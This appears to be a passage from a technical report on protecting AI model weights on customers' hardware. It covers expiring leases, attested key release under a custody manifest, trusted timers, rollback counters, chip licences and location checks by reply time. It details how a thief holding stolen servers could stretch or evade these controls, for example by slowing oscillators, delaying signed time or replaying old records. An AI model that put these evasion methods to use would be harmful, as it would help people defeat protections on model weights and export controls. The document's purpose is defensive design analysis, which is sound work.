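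### How much a thief can generate before the lease ends

The value of the exposure window depends on how fast the stolen hardware runs the model. In September 2025, NVIDIA reported results on the MLPerf industry benchmark for its GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack from the generation before Vera Rubin. Running DeepSeek-R1, an openly released model with 671 billion weights, the rack generated about 2,900 tokens a second per GPU, or about 210,000 in total, while meeting the benchmark's limits on response time.

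| Lease | Renewal every | Outage a customer is sure to survive | Longest exposure window | Tokens from one rack in that window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 hour | 0.75 billion |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 24 hours | 18 billion |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | 127 billion |

These are rough upper estimates for that model and rack. A larger model would run more slowly, and the thief would need enough requests to keep all 72 GPUs busy.

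A thief could use the time left on a lease to generate training data for another model. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If such examples average 5,000 tokens, the set is 4 billion tokens, and the rack could generate it in a little over five hours. A 24-hour lease is long enough to do this several times, while a one-hour lease would cut the thief off after less than a fifth of the work.

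A lease is much less effective against a thief who needs only a few answers. Using the model to find a flaw in one piece of software may take less than an hour, while a day of access is of little use to someone who wants to run a service for thousands of users. Leases are therefore better suited to preventing long-term use than to preventing a thief from using a dangerous capability at all.

### A short lease from the building and a long one from the developer

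The developer can avoid part of the trade-off by requiring two renewals from different places. The software might need a renewal every ten minutes from a small server in the same building and another every seven days from the developer. If the customer's internet connection fails, the local server keeps issuing renewals and the model can run for days. If a thief moves the accelerators to another building, they lose contact with the local server and stop within ten minutes.

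This resembles site binding with Tang, except that the check continues after the server starts. A thief can defeat it in the same ways. Someone who occupies the building keeps the local server and gets the full seven days.

A lease helps most when the stolen server is still running, since it would otherwise keep going indefinitely. It adds less for an emptied server, which already needs the key broker before it can restart. On a self-unlocking server, the software has to store the expiry date with the key and enforce it after every restart, or the thief can begin a new lease by turning the machine off and on. On a captured site, the renewals have to come from someone outside it.

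### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, combines a lease with attested key release. It is still a developer preview, and its specification has not reached version 1.0. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The manifest is a signed policy for a particular set of weights. It identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the software that may run them and states what evidence the hardware must supply. The builder (the company that made the model) and the custodian (who operates the key broker) sign it jointly, so neither can change the policy alone. The manifest can also link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate signing standard, so that customers can check where the weights came from.

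The administrator also has to tell the broker in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise, someone could write a permissive policy, sign it with their own keys and submit it with a request for the model key.

A key release and the lease that follows it work like this:

1. The protected software asks the broker for a single-use challenge, or nonce.
2. The software collects evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the policy requires it. The evidence includes the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key.
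3. The broker checks the manifest, the signatures and certificates behind the evidence, its age, the measurement and any revocation information.
4. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so that only the software that made the request can decrypt it.
5. The software renews its permission at the interval that the parties have set.
6. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop serving the model and wipe its copy of the key.

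OPAQUE calls the protection in the fourth step "channel binding." The last two steps go beyond NVIDIA's key-release flow, which ends when the software starts accepting requests.

Stopping the service matters more than wiping the key, because a loaded model runs without the key. The software could also reset the GPUs to remove the weights.

If the builder or an outside company runs the broker, whoever holds the machines after a theft can't renew their leases without that company's help. If the customer runs the broker on its own premises, whoever captures the site can renew its leases. The joint signatures still prevent the holder from approving new software, but the broker can renew the lease on any machine that already meets the policy.

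Siddique notes that a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If the parties approve a serving program that can export the weights, the broker will give it the key. Someone therefore also has to review the code for ways to export the weights or keys, or to keep serving after the lease ends.

### What the 91 tests and the hardware runs cover

Siddique ran a small public example with version 0.28.2 of OPAQUE's software kit. The example creates a manifest and makes two requests for a placeholder key. The first request included the approved measurement and received the key. The second included a different measurement, as a request from a modified program would, and the broker refused it because that measurement was not on the accepted list.

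The same kit passed all 91 cases in the public test suite. These cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, what happens to the key while the software is running, and the records that link a modified model to the original. Help Net Security reports that the suite's four levels have 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. Siddique describes the result as a self-test of the reference software, not an independent certification.

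The suite tests the code's logic, not the hardware. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. That is useful evidence that the published package matches its source code, but it doesn't show that the code is secure.

According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE's hardware runs tested only the exchange that delivers the key. Testing the lease would also require disconnecting a server after a renewal, sending it requests until it stopped, and comparing the stopping time with the deadline. The tester would then change the host's clock and repeat the test, since a thief would try changing the clock early on.

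Siddique says the deploying team must connect the lease to the program that answers requests and to a suitable source of time. A lease that expires in one program while another keeps answering requests has no effect, and a lease measured by the thief's clock may never expire.

The team also has to make sure that the software erases the key. The kit is written in Python, which manages memory automatically and may leave copies of a value behind. Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The isolated holder is assumed to be unable to read protected memory, so leftover copies would not let them run the model, but the copies would matter if someone later broke the chip's protection.

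### A thief who keeps the server online

A customer who moves a server to a forbidden country doesn't need to disconnect it, because the server passes each renewal for the same reasons that it would pass a new key release. Even a burglar might prefer to keep the server online, because the developer will keep approving renewals until it learns of the theft.

The longest total time for a connected thief is:

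*time to notice the loss + L*

The developer stops renewing the lease once it learns of the theft, but it may have granted the last renewal just before then. If the lease lasts 24 hours and the owner reports a burglary after 12, a thief who keeps the server connected can use the weights for up to 36 hours, while one who disconnects it immediately has at most 24.

If an inspector discovers a secret diversion after 90 days, a one-day lease lets the diverted server run for up to 91 days, and a shorter lease would save less than a day. The lease is still worth having, because without one a revoked server would keep running after the inspection, but the developer needs a separate way to discover the diversion.

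The broker could send a refusal that tells the software to stop at once. This would help against a customer who did not expect to be caught, since the server would stop at its next renewal, at most *r* hours later. A prepared holder would block the refusal and use the rest of the lease.

The developer could also require each renewal request to include the GPU identifiers, which would reveal that someone had moved the model to different cards, or a signed count of the tokens generated since the last renewal. A sudden increase in tokens might show that a customer had begun reselling the service. Neither would identify a server doing ordinary work in the wrong country. The server's network address is weak evidence of its location because the holder can route the connection through the original site. The developer could instead require a location check for renewal.

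### What happens when the renewal service fails

The most practical objection to leases is that they make every customer depend on one service. If the developer's renewal service breaks, honest customers lose the model even though their equipment still works. An attacker who cannot steal a server may still be able to cause such an outage.

Online identity services offer a recent comparison. Biometric Update's *Building resilience into digital identity takes on new urgency* reports that automated login attempts locked thousands of users out of BundID, Germany's government account for digital services. The authorities temporarily disabled password logins, then restored them with an extra email check. The attackers could disrupt the service for legitimate users without taking over their accounts.

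Renewals are easier to defend than password logins because a server can sign its requests with a key that an attacker can't guess. The service can discard unsigned requests with little computation. An attacker could still flood the service's network connection or exploit a fault in its software, and the service might also fail without an attack.

If the check-in service failed, customers would lose the model at different times. With a 24-hour lease, renewals every 8 hours, and renewal times spread evenly across servers, no server stops during the first 16 hours. A quarter have stopped after 18 hours, half after 20 hours, and all after 24 hours. The developer therefore has 16 hours to repair the service before any customer notices. With a one-hour lease and renewals every 20 minutes, it has only 40 minutes.

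The software can't waive the check-in when the renewal service doesn't respond, because a thief could then keep the model running by unplugging the network. The developer has to make outages of the service less likely instead.

Running several renewal services in different places, any of which can extend a lease, protects customers from an outage. But a thief who breaks into any one of them, or bribes someone who operates it, can then get renewals. Requiring two of three services to agree would tolerate the failure or corruption of one, much like splitting a key among sites.

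A customer could also renew without an internet connection. The request and the signed reply are small enough to carry on a memory stick or send by phone as a code, so an administrator at a disconnected site could take a request out and bring a reply back once a week. The developer would still decide each week whether to renew, but a customer that refuses all outside dependence would object to this for the same reason it would object to an online check.

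Renewals over a one-way link are harder. Gray and Cheriton describe a server that regularly sends one message extending many leases and leaves out any file that is about to change. A model developer could similarly broadcast a list of renewed servers and omit the stolen ones. But a server on a one-way link can't send a nonce for the reply to repeat, so the holder could save up renewals and feed them to the chip slowly unless the chip had its own reliable clock.

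Contracts can divide the remaining risk. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* recounts how software suppliers that depended on cloud companies once argued that they were no more responsible for a cloud failure than for a power cut. When customers objected, the suppliers responded with spare capacity, recovery plans, insurance or higher prices. Companies often started with work that suited the available safeguards and moved more important systems to the cloud later. A developer that insists on leases could likewise compensate customers when its own service fails, but compensation would do little to help a hospital or a military commander who needs the model during the outage.

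### Customers who object to a remote off switch

Some buyers would reject a lease even if the renewal service never failed, because the developer could stop renewing it over a commercial dispute or on its own government's orders. For a customer in another country, that risk may be worse than occasional outages.

The concern that a foreign supplier could cut off access extends beyond AI. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. The episode nevertheless strengthened European arguments for using local suppliers.

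Interest in national AI systems rests partly on the same fear of depending on a supplier. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, quotes the view that "you don’t want to be tethered to anybody else". A lease creates this dependence by design, since the model stops if the supplier stops cooperating.

Buyers can instead use openly released weights. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, an opinion piece, argues that a company with its own copy of a model can decide when to replace it. A supplier's update can change the model's behaviour and force a company to repeat hundreds of tests. A leased model could offer the same stability, because the weights stay on the customer's machines, where the developer can't alter them. The customer would still have to trust the developer not to force an upgrade by refusing renewals.

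Developers who worry about misuse see this independence as the problem. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update their weights after release. A lease would let a developer place weights on a customer's machine and still withdraw permission to use them, which is the power the customer fears.

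### China's questions and NVIDIA's answer

The dispute is sharpest when the hardware comes from a rival country. In July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had been calling for location tracking in exported chips. TRT World later reported that the regulator had asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, which NVIDIA denied. At the time, NVIDIA was developing optional location software that customers would install themselves.

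In August 2025 David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a control built into the hardware would create a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He rejected comparisons with phone features that let an owner find or wipe a lost device, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

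A model lease differs from the kill switch Reber opposed because it is part of the developer's software and stops only the developer's model when it expires. The customer can erase that software and use the same GPUs for something else. The lease also needs no hidden access to the chip, since the server requests renewal and stops the model if it gets no reply. NVIDIA can therefore deny that its chips have a kill switch and still support confidential computing that lets a model developer require renewals.

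If a developer refuses to renew a leased model, the customer's GPUs remain usable, but a ministry that runs its benefits system on that model can still lose the system at the developer's discretion. The renewal messages also reveal that a particular machine is active. The developer can reduce suspicion by publishing the message format and signing the messages without encrypting them, so the customer can confirm that they contain only the evidence for renewal. An open standard such as the Weight Custody Manifest makes this inspection easier.

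Some governments may accept protection for the developer's weights if they have a say in running it. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, has backed OPAQUE 3.0, the company's wider system for protecting AI. Its announcement stresses the UAE's sovereign control over how such protection is governed. A government might ask to run the renewal service itself or to appoint a trusted third party that can issue emergency renewals.

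Each concession makes the lease less effective against the party that receives it. If a government can issue renewals, the developer can't use the lease to stop that government from diverting the machines. If a neutral company can issue them, both sides have to trust it to judge whether a refusal is justified, possibly during a war or a trade dispute. Long notice periods have the same effect as long leases, because a promise to keep renewing for 90 days after a disagreement gives the customer 90 more days of use.

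Leases are much easier to introduce where the developer rents accelerators from a cloud company to run its own service. The developer controls both the renewal service and the model's software, so a failed renewal disrupts the developer's service but not the cloud company's other customers. The lease limits how long a cloud company or government that seizes the machines can keep using the model. Buyers who run the model on their own premises must accept the lease as a condition of the sale, and those with a good open model available can refuse.

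## How an isolated chip can tell that its permission has expired

A lease stops a thief only if the protected software can measure how much time has passed, but whoever holds an isolated chip controls almost everything the software could use to measure it. The holder can change the host's clock, hold back messages, cut the power and replace the disk with an old copy. The Weight Custody Manifest leaves the choice of clock to whoever deploys it, so a developer who wants a 24-hour lease has to find a clock that still works on isolated hardware in a thief's possession.

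The table compares five candidates for a server that someone has taken and disconnected.

| Clock | What the holder can do to it | Effect on a 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| The host's clock | Set it back at any time | Never ends |
| A processor timer that the host cannot set | Slow the oscillator that drives it | Ends about 75 minutes late if the timer runs 5 per cent slow |
| Signed time from an outside server | Delay it or block it | Ends only if the software stops when the signed time stops arriving |
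| A counter in permanent memory | Cut the power before the software updates it | Counts events, so it cannot end the lease without a timer |
| A meter of work done | Leave the machine idle and save the allowance | Ends after a fixed amount of output, on no particular date |

An ordinary virtual machine takes its time from the host, so a lease needs a different clock.

### A timer the host cannot set

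Processors from Intel and AMD have a timestamp counter, a number that rises at a fixed rate however fast the cores are running. Software can measure elapsed time by reading it twice. However, the operating system or the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) can often rewrite the number, or change how fast it appears to rise inside a virtual machine.

Newer processors close this gap for protected virtual machines. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's TDX gives each of these machines a virtual counter. If the hypervisor shifts the counter while the virtual machine is paused, the processor reports an error when the machine tries to resume. AMD's equivalent, SecureTSC, keeps each virtual machine's counter rising steadily whatever the hypervisor does.

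NVIDIA's test build uses AMD processors, so a lease on that build would rely on SecureTSC. The feature is optional, but AMD's launch measurement covers the virtual machine's starting configuration, so the key broker can refuse a machine that starts without SecureTSC.

The holder can still attack the timer from outside the chip. The counter takes its rhythm from an oscillator on the circuit board, and someone with a soldering iron could replace that part with a slower one. If the timer runs slow by a fraction *s*, a lease of *L* hours really lasts:

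*L ÷ (1 − s)*

Slowing the oscillator by 5 per cent stretches 24 hours to about 25.3. Hobbyists who speed up this oscillator to make their computers faster usually manage only a few per cent before the links to other components fail, so a thief may not be able to slow it by much more than that.

A Trusted Platform Module is a worse clock. Bettinger and colleagues note that an attacker can misconfigure one to drift by up to 32.5 per cent, which would stretch a 24-hour lease to nearly 36 hours.

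Comparing several clocks makes it harder to slow them undetected. A GPU card normally has its own oscillator, so the software on an eight-GPU server could check the processor's timer against the eight GPU clocks and stop the model if they disagree. To avoid this, the holder would have to slow all nine clocks by the same proportion.

### Signed time from an outside server

A time server can sign its replies, and a holder who can't forge the signature can only delay or block them. As with a lease renewal, the software has to put a nonce in each request and measure how long it waited for the reply, so signed time also depends on a local timer.

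In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) measured how delayed messages affect Triad, a system in which protected programs on several machines keep a shared clock. Other researchers designed Triad to fill a gap in Intel's SGX, which has lacked a supported trusted-time function since 2020. Triad's original code is not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description.

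Each Triad program has to measure how fast its timestamp counter runs. It asks a time server to reply at once, then to wait one second before replying, and compares how far the counter rises each time. The attackers delayed only the one-second replies, by a tenth of a second. As a result, the program calculated that the counter rose by about 3,190 million a second, when the true rate was 2,900 million.

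Its clock then lost 91 milliseconds every second, so a 24-hour lease would last about 26.4 hours. If the software accepted a longer delay of one second, the clock would run at half speed and the lease would last two days.

Triad corrects its clock by getting the time from neighbouring machines, but only after the operating system, which the attacker controls, has interrupted the protected program. With frequent interruptions, the slow clock never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind, but when the attacker made interruptions rare, it kept falling behind for minutes at a time.

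The researchers also sped up one machine's clock, and the honest machines jumped forward to match it. A fast clock doesn't help a thief, but a saboteur might use one to make every lease in a data centre expire early.

TriHaRd, the same group's replacement for Triad, measures the counter's speed over a much longer period. Its software also triggers a check at least every 1.5 seconds instead of waiting for an interruption. Neighbours can confirm or reject a machine's clock but can't change it. In a test with one hostile machine out of three, the slowed clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the true time, whereas Triad's lost 93 milliseconds every second. The hostile machine's clock was available only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 99.98 per cent for the honest machines.

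These results assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines and wants the time service to keep working. A single stolen server loses contact with its neighbours, and under TriHaRd's rules it would stop supplying the time within about two seconds. If the model cannot run without a timestamp, the neighbours do the same job as a local renewal server. But someone who occupies the building keeps the neighbours too and loses only the outside time server, so the developer has to make loss of contact with that server count as expiry.

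### Why a countdown may be enough

A developer may be able to do without the date altogether. The software can store the number of hours left beside the model key and count down with the processor's timer. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. The model key and the decrypted weights exist only in volatile memory.
2. Cutting the power therefore destroys them.
3. After a power cut, the server cannot run the model until the key broker releases the key again, with a new lease.
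4. While the power is on, the timer keeps counting and the software acts on it.
5. The chip therefore needs only a countdown that runs while it has power.

If this is right, the chip needs no battery, calendar or permanent record of the lease, because a thief who turns the machine off to stop the clock also erases the key.

The argument fails at once on a self-unlocking server, where a restart brings back the key with a fresh countdown.

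The countdown can also fail on a server that stores no keys, if it is kept separately from the key. If the GPU's firmware kept the countdown, for instance, the holder could erase it by resetting the GPU, and a virtual machine that still had the key could reload the weights with a fresh 24 hours. The countdown has to be in the same memory as the key, so that nothing erases one without the other.

Some cloud systems can copy a running virtual machine's memory to move it to another host. Restoring an old copy would bring back both the key and the unused hours. AMD's protected virtual machines have a launch policy that sets whether such a move is allowed. The attestation report includes this policy, so the broker should check it.

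A power cut erases everything unless the holder can break into the GPU's package while its memory fades. After a restart, the chip needs a new key release, except where the holder has captured the broker. A recorded reply from the broker can't be reused, because the power cut also erased the temporary private key that could open it.

The remaining claim, that the software acts on the timer, needs qualification. Pausing the virtual machine doesn't help the holder, because the counter keeps rising and the lease runs down while the model is idle. But the hypervisor also decides which parts of the virtual machine run. If one thread checks the timer and others answer requests, the holder can run the others and never run the first.

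The fix is for the serving program to read the timer before every pass through the model and stop once the deadline has passed. In TriHaRd's tests, a protected program took between 0.14 and 1.4 microseconds to get a timestamp from a time service inside the same program. A pass that produces one token for each user might take 20 milliseconds, so the check would add less than 0.01 per cent to that time.

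An isolated chip can tell that its permission has expired if it keeps the key and countdown together, has copying disabled, and checks the countdown on every pass. The drawback is that honest customers lose the rest of their lease in every power cut. If a storm takes out a hospital's electricity and internet connection, the model stays off until the connection returns, even if the lease had six days left.

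### The iPhones that restarted in police storage

Apple's iPhone already works this way. If its owner has unlocked it at least once since it was turned on, the phone holds in memory the keys that protect much of the owner's data, even while it is locked. Forensic tools can extract far more data from a phone in this state, so police keep seized phones charged while they wait for an examination or a court order.

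In November 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on a police document warning that iPhones in a forensic laboratory were restarting by themselves, including phones in aeroplane mode and one in a box that blocks radio signals. The officers suspected that newer iPhones were signalling the others to restart.

Jiska Classen, a security researcher, reverse-engineered iOS 18.1 and found a timer-based feature called inactivity reboot. The Secure Enclave, a small security processor separate from the one that runs the apps, tracks how long the phone has been locked. After three days it notifies the operating system, which restarts the phone. The restart removes the keys from memory, and the phone then needs the passcode.

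The officers have the same options as the thief. If they leave the phone on the charger, the timer runs out, and if they let the battery die, the keys disappear sooner. Blocking radio signals makes no difference because the timer doesn't depend on receiving a message. Google added a similar three-day restart to Android in April 2025.

A phone's owner can recover from an unwanted restart in a few seconds by typing the passcode, but an AI server needs the developer's permission to start again, and its customers lose service in the meantime. The phone is good evidence that an isolated device can count hours and erase its keys while held by people who want to stop it, but not that customers would accept the same behaviour in a data centre.

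### Keeping a permission across restarts

A customer who can't reach the developer after every power cut needs a server that stores its remaining permission and resumes from there. Storing an expiry date only helps if the server can get the current date after a restart, and a processor timer can't supply it. On RISC-V, an open processor design, the timer counts ticks since the last restart, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026). Any firmware with the highest privilege can also set the timer to any value.

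The server would need a battery-powered calendar clock that the holder can't adjust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists such clocks as a subject for research. Temperature affects a clock's speed, so the clock has to correct itself, and a holder may try to heat it, cool it or disturb its power supply. The report suggests placing the battery inside the protected enclosure and erasing keys if the battery is removed or runs low.

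The software could store the number of hours left instead of a date, and count only while the machine is on. This raises a different problem, rollback: the holder can replace the current record with an older one. Encrypting or signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the older record is also genuine. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on protected environments that keep shared records, says that these environments still do not guarantee that a program resumes in the state it left. Whoever controls the operating system can give the program old data.

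The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in permanent memory that can go up but never down. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes the method. Each time the software saves its records, it hashes them together with the counter's current value and signs the result. When it loads the records, it checks that the value saved with them equals the counter.

Suppose a licence has 20 hours left and the counter is at 41. The holder copies the disk, runs the model for 15 hours and shuts down. The software has now recorded 5 hours left, and the counter has moved to 42. The holder then restores the old copy, but the software rejects its 20-hour record because it contains the number 41, which no longer matches the counter.

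A holder can still exploit the gap between saves by cutting the power. If the software records use once an hour, a holder who cuts the power after 59 minutes uses none of the allowance and can do it again. The software should instead deduct each hour before it begins. A 24-hour allowance then covers at most 24 starts, and an honest customer loses up to an hour in each power cut. The 2025 hardware report similarly proposes that chips round recorded use up at every start. It also suggests a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the exact figure as the power fails.

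A protected virtual machine could use the monotonic counters in a Trusted Platform Module. The virtual machine has to check that it is connected to the same module each time, or the holder could substitute a new module with a lower count.

### Licences for a stated amount of computation

A chip can measure how much computation it has done instead of how much time has passed. Offline licensing is a proposal to make AI chips stop working once they use up their licence, a small signed file that permits a certain amount of computation. Its supporters mostly want to use it to enforce export controls on chips, whatever model runs on them.

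Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence limits the number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can already count them. His sample licence allows one named chip 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

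When the chip starts, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence and checks four things: the licence names this chip, its number is higher than that of any licence already used, the allowance is reasonable, and the regulator's signature is valid. If they all pass, the chip records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work. The meter falls with every cycle, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

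The design needs three security features. The chip must verify its firmware before starting, or the owner could install a version without the meter. It must also have rollback protection, a counter that stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. Finally, it needs permanent memory that the owner can't alter, to record which licences it has used. Petrie concluded from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 probably has all three, though he could not tell how much of its permanent memory was free.

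The shortage of memory affects how long each licence has to last. The safest place to record a used licence is a set of tiny fuses. The chip can burn each one only once, and it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Restarts also use up licences, because the chip loses whatever is left on its meter when the power is cut.

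Petrie's alternative for a chip without safe memory is to make it request a new licence every time it starts, and to include a random number in each request. This has the same trade-off as the countdown in volatile memory.

### Delivering licences without a network

Offline licensing suits isolated sites because the licence is a file. In Petrie's scheme, the owner of air-gapped chips collects their identity numbers and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. Someone then carries the signed licences back to the site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows chips to renew their licences either digitally or manually.

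Because the licences are numbered in order, the chip doesn't need to send a nonce first. Licences could therefore enter a site through a one-way link, which an ordinary online check-in can't use. However, the owner can stockpile licences before moving the chips somewhere forbidden. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

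A meter that counts a chip's work has a clear advantage over a clock, because slowing the meter also slows the chip. But the licence doesn't run out while the chip is idle. A thief with an allowance of seven days' continuous use can make it last more than five months by running a stolen server for an hour a day.

A model developer could apply the same idea without special chips by having the serving program count tokens as well as hours and stop at whichever limit comes first. For a server that normally produces 170 million tokens a day, a limit of 200 million per lease would leave an honest customer some room. It would also cap a thief's output even if the thief slowed the clock.

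Petrie acknowledges that his firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack. Someone could tamper with the wiring so that the meter misses some cycles, or disable the part that halts the chip. He argues that doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive. That is a reasonable standard for export controls, which aim to keep whole data centres out of a rival's hands, but much weaker protection for a model's weights, because a thief may need to tamper with only the eight GPUs in one server.

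### Proposals to make chip licences compulsory

In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was planning a bill on smuggled AI chips. It would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules to have exported chips report their location and to prevent a chip from starting up without a proper licence under the export controls. Reuters described the start-up lock as the more technically difficult of the two.

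Later that month Foster helped introduce the Chip Security Act, which focuses on location. A start-up lock of the kind he described would act like a key broker at boot, so it would not stop a running server unless the licence could also expire during use.

Denying a chip its operating licence would also stop the customer's own programs, so NVIDIA's objection to kill switches applies more strongly to operating licences than to a lease on a model.

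### What engineers have built since 2024

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months, and that chips could have the feature within a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed hardware controls and rated on-chip licences and off-switches as still needing research and development. He cites an earlier assessment that on-chip mechanisms lack functional prototypes. His review also includes an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough chips to have them.

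The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy a licence that unlocks extra features on a processor they already own. It shows that chips can check licences in ordinary use. But its customers have much less to gain from breaking the check than someone who has stolen an AI server.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing a single firmware meter with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, which would be harder to attack physically. Each circuit would control an essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data. It would generate a random 128-bit nonce and enable that logic only after receiving a licence signed for that nonce. To use the chip without permission, a thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them.

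Every circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, so the design needs no protected permanent memory. Each circuit would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, and ten thousand circuits would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

The drawback is that the exchange is two-way. Each chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of air-gapped sites may worry about what else is in them. His stated goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The design has not yet been built, and companies can't add it to chips they have already sold.

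### Whether the chip or the software carries out the wipe

In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip whose meter reaches zero halts and waits for another licence, but the steps he lists do not include clearing its memory. If a regulator in the holder's country issues the licences, the stolen model could still be in memory when the next licence arrives. The chip should therefore erase the weights and the key when a developer's lease expires.

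On current GPUs, the software around the accelerator has to check the deadline and enforce it. Once the deadline has passed, the serving program can refuse further requests, overwrite the weights in GPU memory, erase its copy of the model key and end its session with each GPU. A data-centre GPU can overwrite all its memory in less than a second.

The holder can't do much to interfere, because a GPU whose session has ended needs a reset that scrubs its memory. If the holder crashes the virtual machine before it overwrites anything, the weights may stay on the GPU, but nobody has the session keys needed to send the GPU work.

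The more likely weakness is a fault in the serving program, such as a second process that keeps answering requests. According to Classen, the kernel on Apple's phones deliberately crashes the system if an orderly restart doesn't happen in time. To guard against a faulty serving program, a protected virtual machine's kernel could similarly crash the machine unless the program confirms the wipe within a minute. The crash would destroy the session keys and the model key.

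Apple's security processor counts the hours, but the main operating system performs the restart, so someone who had taken over the kernel might be able to prevent it. A lease that runs entirely inside the virtual machine depends on that machine's kernel in the same way.

Enforcement on the accelerator would keep working despite a fault in the virtual machine. NVIDIA's chips already contain small RISC-V control processors that could keep a countdown. The timer would be only as reliable as the firmware that can set it, so NVIDIA would have to write and vouch for all of that firmware. A mistake would affect every customer who used the feature, whereas a developer can correct its own serving program in the next release.

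Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe another option, a separate guard processor that sits with the AI chip in a secure enclosure. The enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and that owners could add it to existing chips. Ansari points out that a guard which handles all of a chip's traffic might slow the chip down, and that nobody has published figures on how much.

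A chip-enforced lease fits most naturally into the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic in which only the accelerator can use the model key. The key, the weights and the countdown would then all be in the accelerator's volatile memory. Resetting the accelerator would erase all three, and the holder would have to go back to the key broker.

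## Location checks by signal delay

A diverted server can keep renewing its lease unless the developer knows where it is. The customer may lie about the location, and a network address is easy to disguise.

Satellite navigation is little better. Researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and GPS often works badly inside data centres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The isolated holder can also fake any position that the device works out from outside signals.

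Brass and Aarne favour timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close.

### How a reply time limits distance

A landmark is a server at a known place that times a chip's replies in order to bound its distance. One check has four steps:

1. The landmark picks a fresh nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the chip.
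2. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that never leaves it, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes the time again and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

*greatest distance = round-trip time × speed of the signal ÷ 2*

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km between the chip and the landmark. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. A chip that replies in 4 milliseconds is within 600 km of the landmark, or within 400 km if the signal travelled entirely through fibre.

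The check uses only the landmark's clock, so the holder gains nothing by slowing the server's timer. The holder can't prepare the answer in advance either, because nobody can predict the nonce.

The time the chip spends signing also adds to the measured distance. If a signature takes 3 milliseconds, a chip in the next room could appear to be 450 km away. Distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum described in 1993, addresses this problem. The device answers the timed challenges with trivial calculations on values it has already committed to, then signs a record of the exchange afterwards. An AI server could similarly agree on a temporary secret with the landmark, then answer each nonce with a short code that takes microseconds to calculate from that secret.

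### Ruling out China from Singapore

The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,975 km from Singapore. Light takes 13.2 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply within 13 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,950 km away, so it isn't in Hainan. The rest of mainland China is even farther away.

The reply doesn't establish that the chip is in Singapore. It could be in Vietnam, Thailand or Indonesia, or even on Fiery Cross Reef, an artificial island with a Chinese airstrip about 1,350 km from Singapore. A smuggled data centre is unlikely there, but a developer who wanted to exclude the reef would have to cut the limit to 9 milliseconds.

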